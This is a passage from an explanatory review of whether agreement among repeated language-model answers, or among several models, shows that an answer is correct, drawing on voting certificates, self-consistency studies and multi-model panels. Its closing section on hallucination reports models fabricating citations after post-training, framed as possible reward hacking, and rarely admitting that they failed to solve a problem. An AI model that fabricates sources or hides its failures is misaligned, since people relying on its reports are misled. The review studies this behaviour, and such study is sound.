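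CITE and the older Martingale Majority Certificate differ most when answers scatter widely. If one answer appears in 30% of attempts and fourteen others appear in 5% each, the first is clearly the mode, or most common answer, and CITE can certify it. The Martingale Majority Certificate is not designed to, because that answer does not outnumber the rest combined. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the mode in 93% of runs within 512 attempts, while the Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs with 2,048. CITE can therefore certify an answer even when agreement is quite low.

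Ota and colleagues describe their guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness" and suggest combining it with a separate signal of correctness. In one of their tests, on a set of emergency-room cases, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B was so consistent that CITE certified its answer at least 98% of the time, after about 12 attempts on average. A certificate on such a case means that the model would keep making the same triage decision, but that decision could still be unsafe.

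Both guarantees also require separate attempts at a fixed prompt. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that if the attempts branch from shared opening reasoning, a certificate of this type covers only the answers that follow from that opening. They also ran a similar certificate on the AIME attempts, testing whether the leading answer had more than half the votes. It certified 24% of the problems, including all 26 on which the first ten attempts all agreed. Over the whole set, the most common answer was right on only 38% of problems, with responses limited to a rather short 1,024 tokens.

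### When agreement does imply correctness

To get from the mode to the truth, the user needs to know something about how the model goes wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out one such condition. Let *p*\* be the right answer's share of attempts and *b* the share of the most common wrong answer. All the wrong answers together have share 1 − *p*\*. Suppose that no single wrong answer holds more than 1/*L* of that, where *L* is at least 1:

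*b* ≤ (1 − *p*\*) / *L*.

If the mode is wrong, its share is *b*. Since 1 − *p*\* cannot exceed 1, *b* cannot exceed 1/*L*. So if the mode's share is greater than 1/*L*, the mode must be right.

If no wrong answer ever gets more than half of a model's errors, *L* is 2, and agreement above 50% is enough to show that an answer is correct. If no wrong answer gets more than a third, *L* is 3 and the threshold drops to 33%. At *L* = 1, a single wrong answer may account for all the errors. The threshold is then 100%, which no share can exceed, so by this argument even unanimous agreement is no reason to believe an answer. True-or-false questions, such as whether a conjecture is true, always have *L* = 1 because they have only one wrong answer.

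The threshold applies to the share the mode would have over unlimited attempts. Agreement in a small sample tends to overstate that share, because the most common answer in a sample is partly there by chance. In Khanbayov and Kurban's example, four answers have true shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The mode's share is therefore 50%, but average agreement is 67% with two attempts and 54% with eight.

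A harder problem is that nobody can compute *L* without knowing which answers are wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring it on questions with an answer key, then using the threshold on questions without one. This works only if errors on the new questions are at least as scattered as errors on the old ones. The value of *L* must also hold for every question, since an average would not cover the questions where errors cluster most.

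### Redrawing the same chart

Khanbayov and Kurban estimated *L* with questions about charts. Their program generates data, draws it as a chart and computes the answer to a question about it, such as which bar is tallest or what value a line reaches. It then redraws the data seven times with different colours, fonts, gridlines or plotting software. All eight drawings have the same right answer, so any disagreement comes from the model.

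The researchers tested three open-weight models that read images. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or early 2025, which makes them small and old by the standards of late 2026. Each model answered questions about 1,050 sets of drawings covering seven chart types. The temperature was zero, so agreement here means agreement across drawings, not across random attempts at one prompt. For numerical answers, they took the median of the eight readings instead of a vote and allowed an error of 5%.

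| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one reading | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Vote over eight attempts at one drawing | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Vote over eight drawings | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |
| Right when agreement was in the top tenth of its scale | 90.5% | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| Median *L* where the mode was wrong | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

Repeating the question about the same drawing barely helped. Redrawing the chart raised accuracy by five or six points, probably because misreadings that depended on the layout did not recur when the layout changed. The choice of plotting software mattered most. Two readings disagreed 46% of the time when the software differed and 36% when it was the same. Changing the software can therefore expose errors that come from the drawing, but if a model misreads the chart however it is drawn, its attempts will still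 agree on a wrong answer.

Low agreement was also a useful warning sign, because the models were nearly always wrong when it occurred. Accuracy rose steadily with agreement. On two of the three models, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own token probabilities did, and on the third it did about equally well. Even so, between 8 and 14% of the answers in the highest band of agreement were wrong.

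Khanbayov and Kurban's estimates of *L* for non-numerical questions on which the most common answer was wrong show why. The medians were 1.33 and 1.50, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%. But half of these questions had a lower *L* than the median, and so a higher threshold. In 27 to 31% of them, all the wrong readings gave the same answer (*L* was exactly 1), so no threshold below 100% would have been safe for the whole set. The individual estimates are rough because there were only eight readings per question, and many of the cases were scatter plots (70% for the 3B model).

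An earlier run of the study had produced the opposite result, with token probabilities beating agreement on every model. This happened because a space in a folder name stopped one of the two plotting programs from working, and the generator silently drew every chart with the other. The eight checks therefore lost their most important difference, which made their agreement weaker evidence. The researchers then redrew the charts and reran the models, but the corrected results still cover only synthetic charts from one generator.

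### Training a model on its own consensus

Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate, even if agreement tends to accompany right answers. In each of five runs, Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 250 charts of five types, using its own majority answers as labels, and tested it on 100 charts of two other types. On the new chart types, agreement rose and accuracy fell in every run. Accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points for single readings and by 10 to 27 points for votes over eight drawings. On the types used in training, the accuracy of the vote also fell in every run, by 4 to 21 points. The accuracy of single readings fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in the other two.

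Yet the best-known study of training on majority answers reports large gains. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model make 64 attempts at each question in a test set. Without using an answer key, they rewarded attempts that matched the majority answer, updated the model and repeated the process. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on single attempts rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of 500 competition problems. But its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

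Cordero-Encinar and Duncan explain part of the gain. In their analysis, one round of this training multiplies the probability of the majority answer by some factor *w*, set by how strongly the training penalises departures from the original model, and then rescales everything to add up to 1. An answer with share *p* that wins the vote ends up with

*wp* / (1 + (*w* − 1)*p*).

With *w* = 10, the most common answer's share rises from 40% to 87%. If that answer is right, a single attempt is much more likely to be correct, although the vote would have found the answer anyway. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, the right answer's share falls below 7%. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also cite work in which training on consensus without the penalty led to gains at first and then collapse.

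Sharpening of this kind cannot lift accuracy above that of the original vote, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan measured at 62.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems. The trained model reached 83.4%, so its most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to taking a fresh vote as the model improves, which gives better labels in later rounds. They also found gains on problem sets that the model had not trained on. However, some of the improvement may have had little to do with the labels. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and warnings in other studies about memorised test questions.

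Several differences could explain why one study found gains and the other losses. Zuo and colleagues trained text models on mathematics, taking new votes as training went on, and mostly tested them on the questions used in training. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one image model on a fixed set of labels and gave most weight to its results on chart types it had not trained on. They present their result as a case where the method fails, not as a refutation of the gains others have reported.

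How widely the wrong answers are spread probably matters too. Suppose 10% of attempts give the right answer, 20% give the most common wrong answer, and the other 70% are split among many other wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but the 70% still get no reward, just as they would with an answer key. If 75% of attempts give the same wrong answer, all of them are wrongly rewarded. Fine-tuning on fixed labels lacks even the protection that scattered errors provide, because it trains the model towards the label however few attempts supported it. Neither study tested this explanation.

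Later work on Zuo and colleagues' method has focused on cases where the majority answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which training rewards a popular false answer, and that answer's share of the vote then grows each round. Its method uses outside tools to break the cycle. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that the right solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

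Training on consensus also changes what agreement means afterwards. In Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's tests, the smallest model needed an average of 87 attempts for a certificate before a similar form of training and 61 after it. Its accuracy had also risen, but the number of attempts would have fallen just as much without that improvement. Anyone who had measured how often answers with 90% agreement were right before the training would have to measure it again.

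### How likely is a unanimous answer to be right?

Bayes' rule shows what a user needs besides agreement to estimate the probability that an answer is right. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that on 80% of questions the right answer has a 0.7 share of attempts, and on the other 20% one wrong answer has a 0.9 share. The remaining attempts are spread over answers too rare to win a vote.

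A user makes ten attempts at a question and all ten agree. On the first kind of question this happens with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. On the second it happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that the unanimous answer is right is therefore

(0.8 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 24%.

If only seven of the ten agree, the same calculation gives about 95%. The weaker majority is much better evidence because this model's attempts typically split on the questions it gets right.

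The order reverses if the model becomes more consistent on the questions it can answer. The last column of the table shows this case, with the right answer's share raised from 0.7 to 0.95 and everything else unchanged.

| Attempts that agree | Chance of being right, share 0.7 | Chance of being right, share 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 24% | 87% |
| 9 of 10 | 56% | 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 83% | 61% |
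| 7 of 10 | 95% | 42% |

In both columns the most common answer is right on 80% of questions, and no number of extra attempts would change that. Yet a user who sees the same ten votes should draw opposite conclusions in the two cases. The proportion of misleading questions also matters. If it were 5% instead of 20%, a unanimous answer in the first column would have a 61% chance of being right.

The charts resembled the last column because accuracy on them rose with agreement, and this may be the more common pattern. But establishing that required an answer key, and the result applies to charts of that kind read by those models. For a calculation nobody has done before, the user would have to assume the same mix as in problems people have already solved. The reasons for agreement may well differ between the two. A model's attempts may agree on the solved problems because it uses a correct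 method, and on the new one because every attempt is prone to the same mistake.

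## How often do attempts agree on a wrong answer, and why?

A model that gives the same wrong answer nearly every time will pass any test based on agreement. The largest measurement of how often this happens is in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to answer GPQA and AIME questions. GPQA questions have four options, and an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The attempts were collected by 53 students in a graduate computer science class, with 50 attempts per question at temperature 1. Several students often had the same question, but each wrote their own prompts.

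A batch is one student's 50 attempts at one question. The table shows the results for GPQA, and its last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Batches with at least 80% agreement | Of these, wrong | Confidently wrong, share of all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 17% |
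| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 37% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. On the questions students gave to both models, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right in 48% of batches and mini's in 52%. Asking mini to reason before answering did not make high agreement more common, but it made high agreement a more reliable sign that the answer was right. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

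Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the class's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. In GPQA batches where all 50 attempts agreed, GPT-4.1 was right 59% of the time, mini 74%, and mini with step-by-step reasoning 83%. Among the fifth of its AIME batches with the highest agreement, GPT-4.1 was right in only 42%. But just 12% of its individual AIME attempts were right, so high agreement was still some evidence of a right answer.

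Some of the agreement on GPQA depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's vote kept the same answer across the different orders on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also avoided option D whatever it contained. Repeated attempts can therefore agree because a model favours a certain position in the list, regardless of which answer is there.

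GPT-4.1 came out in 2025 and, unlike most leading models now, was not trained to reason at length before answering. Ding's only data on newer models come from a small check in which three Claude models each attempted 48 GPQA questions ten times. These models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. The answer Opus gave most often was right on only 58% of the questions, a low score for a leading 2026 model on this test. Ding also found signs that some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so the 36% figure may be too high.

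The rate seems lower for reasoning models on mathematics. On about 7% of the competition problems in Ma and Zhang's tests, the vote was wrong and at least five of eight new attempts repeated the same wrong answer.

### A favourite wrong answer

There are two ways fifty attempts could come to agree on a wrong answer. The model may simply have a favourite wrong answer to that question, which each attempt gives with high probability, independently of the others. Or something else may tie the attempts in a batch together, so that they agree more than the model's usual preferences would predict. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement the favourite answer explains:

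1. Set aside one batch in which the vote was wrong.
2. Use the other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how its wrong attempts divide among the wrong answers.
3. Simulate many batches of independent attempts with those probabilities, and keep the ones in which the vote is wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated batches by the average agreement in the real ones.

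A result of 100% means that independent draws with a fixed favourite answer are enough to explain the agreement. The GPT-4.1 models' results were 81 to 93% on GPQA and 59 to 78% on the AIME. A cruder simulation that spread the wrong attempts evenly over the wrong answers explained only 34 to 55% of the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues then ran five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families on both sets of questions, with a single prompt and four batches of 32 attempts per question. In all ten combinations of model and question set, the result was 100% or slightly more. The excess arises because estimating a preference from only three other batches slightly overstates it. For these models, a favourite wrong answer is enough to explain why the attempts agreed.

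The shortfall in the GPT-4.1 data may come from the students' prompts. If one student's wording draws the model towards one wrong answer and another's towards a different one, pooling their batches makes each preference look weaker than it was. A simulation that let the favoured wrong answer vary from batch to batch produced more agreement on the AIME than was observed. But every GPT-4.1 batch came from the class and every open-weight batch from the controlled experiment, so the difference between the two sets of data could also come from the models.

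The wording of the prompt seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of answer batches from GPT-4.1 mini, with each batch in a pair generated from a different student's prompt for the same question. The most common answer differed between the two batches in 40% of pairs on GPQA and 82% on the AIME. On GPQA, it differed even in 17% of the pairs whose first batch had at least 98% agreement. Another person's wording can therefore expose an unstable answer that fifty attempts at one prompt would not, much as redrawing a chart did in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment.

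None of this explains why attempts agree on a particular wrong answer. The cause could be a common misconception in the training data, a misleading answer choice or an error in the question.

### Condorcet's theorem and correlated voters

Condorcet's jury theorem can be put in numbers. If *n* independent voters, with *n* odd, choose between two answers and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

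Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Correlated voters carry less information, and the variance of their vote shows why Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's twenty attempts were worth only about two. Let *r* be the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. The variance of the share of voters who are right is then

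*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If *n* independent voters each choose an answer with probability *p*, the variance of its vote share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair of voters has correlation *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large, so *n* correlated voters produce as steady a vote share as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.2, a hundred voters count as about five, and no number of voters can count as more than 1/*r*, which is five. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives the example of a thousand-member committee with *r* = 0.1, which is worth about ten independent members.

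The effective number of voters measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Two committees whose members have the same accuracy and correlation can have quite different majority error rates. Suppose members of committee A are right with probability 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.6 on the other half, while members of committee B are right with probability 0.8 on 90% of questions and 0.3 on the other 10%. In both committees, a single member is right 75% of the time and *r* is 0.12, so neither committee can count as more than about eight independent voters.

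| Voters | Committee A's majority is right | Committee B's majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 11 | 88% | 90% |
| 101 | 99% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Committee A improves slowly, but its accuracy keeps rising toward 100% as it grows, because its members are better than chance on every question. Committee B does slightly better at first and then levels off, because its members are more likely to be wrong than right on a tenth of questions. Aksu proves that as a committee grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that shared circumstances push every member's accuracy below one half. If that never happens, correlation only slows the committee's improvement, but on questions where it does happen, adding members doesn't help.

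When one model repeatedly attempts a fixed prompt, the shared circumstance is the question, and the floor is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. This floor can't be determined from an average correlation, since committees A and B have the same average correlation but different floors. Finding it requires measuring how accuracy varies from question to question, which takes an answer key.

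Software engineers faced the same problem before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a study published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and each version was run on a million random inputs. Most versions were highly reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, because separate authors had found the same parts of the problem hard. Separately trained language models might also find the same parts of a problem hard, and learning from much of the same text could give them further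 errors in common.

### Voting where nothing can check the answer

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions for which no proof checker or program could confirm an answer. Each question had two possible answers. The set included 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 from Com2Sense about whether a described scenario makes sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, and 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered each question 25 times, for up to 125 pooled votes per question.

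The table compares the accuracy of a single attempt with that of a vote over 25 attempts by the same model, for three of the models at temperature 1.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 74.0% → 79.9% | 80.1% → 80.0% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
| Forecasts | 50.1% → 49.3% | 49.3% → 45.4% | 51.8% → 52.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.1% → 11.7% | 11.7% → 8.7% | 21.4% → 20.2% |
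| Com2Sense | 62.5% → 38.9% | 65.0% → 41.2% | 75.6% → 77.1% |

Most of the differences are small, and each set had 100 questions or fewer, too few to detect a gain of a few points. Voting could not be expected to improve the forecasts, because single attempts were no better than a coin toss.

Two of the rows are harder to interpret. The models did far worse than guessing on Humanity's Last Exam, but the exam leaves out questions that leading models could answer when it was built. For yes-or-no questions, that selects for cases where models favour the wrong answer. On Com2Sense, voting lowered accuracy by 23 to 24 points for three of the four models with results. A drop that large requires many close votes, in which the wrong answer won but a large share of attempts were right. However, the winning answer differed between temperatures 0.7 and 1 on only 1.5% of the questions, which is less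 often than close votes would have changed. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the program scored the responses.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried other ways of using the votes, including the Surprisingly Popular method, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues designed for crowds in which only a minority knows the truth. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. For example, most people might say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The few who know the capital is Harrisburg vote no, but they also expect most people to vote yes. If 80% vote yes when voters predicted 92% on average, "no" has more support than expected, so the method chooses it.

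This method works only if some voters know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake. The language models did not behave this way. For the pooled models on Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the method's choice was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets the opposite choice did no better than chance. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence did not help consistently either. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was right.

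In a final experiment, the researchers gave models questions with no correct answer. They showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Some pairs reached 0.35. If both models chose the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they gave the same letter 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

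Kappa already corrects for two models both choosing C often, so these pairs must have responded to the strings themselves in similar ways. Shared factual knowledge cannot explain the agreement, because the strings contain no facts. The experiment does not show how much such habits matter when a question has a right answer and the model knows something about it. They probably matter most when the model is close to guessing.

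### Does voting in mathematics need a verifier?

Voting can improve accuracy in mathematics without a verifier. Wang and colleagues' original program only counted final answers, and it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points. They used the answer key only afterwards, to score the results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute voting's gains in mathematics to verifiers that filter out wrong answers, not to any link between agreement and truth, but Wang and colleagues' result means that verifiers cannot be the whole explanation.

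The data in *Consensus is Not Verification* support the same objection. The researchers collected 200 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The most common answer, which can be found without a verifier, was right on 74 to 96% of the problems, depending on the model.

A better explanation is that attempts at a mathematics problem can give many different wrong answers, while a yes-or-no question has only one. If 40% of attempts are right, the right answer easily wins the vote when the other 60% are spread over a dozen whole numbers, but loses when they all give the same wrong answer. In this respect, two-answer questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable.

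With a verifier, one correct attempt is enough, however few others agree with it, so accuracy can rise with coverage instead of stopping at the accuracy of the vote. A verifier can also identify problems where the vote is wrong, which vote counts cannot do reliably. When the most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, 65 to 87% of all the wrong attempts gave that answer. On AIME problems, the range was 20 to 63%. Wrong answers in mathematics therefore scatter on many problems but cluster on others as tightly as in a multiple-choice test.

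### Do different models make different mistakes?

If one model keeps making the same mistakes, the obvious remedy is to ask several models. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether this works.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from a dozen developers. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes.

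*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), by a different Liu from the mathematician quoted earlier, found that agreement between models worked well. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. One method took the most common answer among the 12. The other asked DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 to solve the problem separately, without seeing the candidates, and chose the candidate whose answer matched that of most of these three models.

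| Problem set | Qwen's own vote | Choice by the other models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% |

The two studies differ mainly in what they compare the vote with. Manrique and colleagues compare it with the best of the 15 models, whereas Liu compares it with repeated attempts by one model that was not the best. Voting on Colombian law also did well against a typical model. It beat the 15 models' average of 74.6% by almost ten points, and it beat 11 of them individually. Liu's panel, meanwhile, sometimes did worse than its best member. On a set of programming problems, where Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs, the panel's choice was right 90.9% of the time and its best member was right 93.3% of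 the time. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter even when the voters' errors are uncorrelated. If three independent voters are right 90, 60 and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. If the weaker two improve to 80%, the majority is right 93% of the time. The accuracy of the models in the Colombian study ranged from 57.7 to 90.5%, and each had one vote. Ma and Zhang's pairing of a weak model with a stronger one also scored slightly below the stronger model alone.

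Liu's largest gain, the improvement over Qwen's own vote on AIME 2024, also came partly from consulting stronger models. A direct vote by all four models scored 70%, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the score to 77%. To separate the effect of mixing models from that of their strength, Liu compared mixed panels with panels made of repeated attempts by a single model, averaged over the four models so that both kinds had the same average accuracy. The mixed panels did better by 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

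So diversity itself can help, but the evidence for a large benefit comes from 30 problems. The models also scored surprisingly low. Ma and Zhang's Qwen3-30B, a smaller relative of Liu's Qwen model, scored 84% on more recent competition problems, so Liu's set-up may have lowered the models' scores.

The model that is best at a certain kind of question is usually a better guide than a vote among different models, unless the others are nearly as accurate. But identifying the best model requires an answer key for similar questions. Without an answer key, a vote among different models protects against relying on a single poor model.

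### How much diversity a panel has

Liu measured the correlation between errors, averaged over five problem sets. It was 0.68 between attempts by one model, 0.52 between three sizes of Qwen model and 0.47 between models from different developers. By the formula for effective voters, four attempts by one model count as 1.3 independent voters and four models from different developers as 1.7. Most of the drop in correlation came from using different models, even from the same developer, and changing developers added little.

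Manrique and colleagues found something similar when they grouped the 15 models by how often they chose the same option. The groups matched ability more closely than developer, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strong models would give similar answers anyway, because they are all usually right. Ding's data are more informative because they cover only mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 shared GPQA questions that both got wrong. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong. The sample is tiny, but Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

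Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, can overstate a panel's ability. In the Colombian study, coverage was 98.4% for 15 models. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the group has the knowledge to answer the questions but voting cannot extract it. However, on questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

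### When every model agrees

A user with no answer key may care less about the panel's overall accuracy than about whether a unanimous answer is safe to accept. Liu reports how often all four models agreed and how often they were then right:

| Problem set | All four agreed | Right when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 20% | 100% |
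| OlympiadBench | 53% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% |

The two perfect scores come from 16 problems in total. Liu describes unanimous errors as close to zero in competition mathematics, but all four models agreed on a wrong answer 4% of the time on OlympiadBench, which consists of olympiad problems, and 3% of the time on GPQA.

Liu derives a formula for this rate. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy, *r* the correlation between their errors, and *s* the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. The chance that all *M* models agree on that answer is

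*s*ᴹ × Π ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), multiplied over *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1,

where *k* = 1/*r* − 1. The product after *s*ᴹ is the chance that all the models are wrong. For four models with *a* = 70% and *r* = 0.47 it is about 11%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. Whether being wrong together also means agreeing depends on *s*. If half of all wrong answers are the tempting one, the four models agree on it on 0.7% of problems, and if four-fifths are, on 4.7%. A panel can therefore be wrong together fairly often and still give a warning by disagreeing, as long as its wrong answers vary. Multiple-choice questions make such a warning less likely because they offer so few ways to be wrong.

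The formula needs an answer key to estimate all three quantities. It also assumes that the models favor only one wrong answer per question. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options and the models may favor several wrong ones, the formula predicted that the panel would agree on a wrong answer 41% of the time. The actual rate was 14%, and a version that allowed for several favored wrong answers predicted 15.5%.

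Liu also examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed and were marked wrong. The models were right on two, but the program that compared answers didn't recognise a different way of writing the answer. Correcting these raises the accuracy of unanimous answers on GPQA from 77% to 85%. On a third, the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave the same energy per gram. The other three were more serious. In one, about a particle accelerator called a synchrocyclotron, every model made the same assumption about how the particles gain energy and arrived at 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key has 3,536. Adding a model from another developer would have exposed the mistake only if that model had set up the problem differently.

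## Can a model find the mistakes in its own solution?

Counting answers could not show that all four of Liu's models had made the same assumption about the synchrocyclotron, but a checker that reads the solutions might question it. In self-grading, the checker is the model that made the assumption, so how likely it is to question the assumption depends on why models write false things.

### Why models hallucinate

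In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They show that this would lead the model to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection were true.

Their proof uses the model as a judge of statements. Mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random false ones, and count the model as calling a statement valid if it assigns it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. Let *c* be the share of the mixture that the model classifies wrongly. The share of its own output that is false is then at least

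2*c* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid statements and *δ* is a calibration error that pretraining tends to keep small.

Suppose a model has to name a person's birthday that never appears in its training text, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the true one, and gets half the mixture wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, about the same as guessing a date at random.

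Models also make mistakes about rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Similarly, when many species in a collection have only one specimen, a naturalist suspects that many others remain undiscovered. *Innovation* (2026) adds further lower bounds to an earlier version of this result.

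Models make mistakes for reasons other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Models also repeat errors from their training text and fail on problems that no feasible computation could solve.

In the second stage, post-training, developers try to make the model more accurate and useful. Their tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer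 would lose nine points.

In mathematics, too, models rarely indicate that they have failed to solve a problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs. Only 114 of over 1,700 wrong solutions included a statement that the problem had not been solved, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3.

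Showing that rewards cause hallucination is harder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open-weight models. The fabrication rate for citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. The models may just have learned to follow instructions, and so to supply citations when a user asks for them.

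### Why an error can look right to its author

Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the same probabilities to generate a statement and to judge it. Something similar can happen when a model rereads its own solution. If it has learned a theorem without one of the conditions, it will apply the theorem where that condition fails, and the step will look correct when it checks. *Theorist Toolbox* makes the point that a model instructed to mark doubtful steps cannot mark an error it doesn't perceive, although Claude Opus 4.8 did mark some real weaknesses in its own economic argument there.

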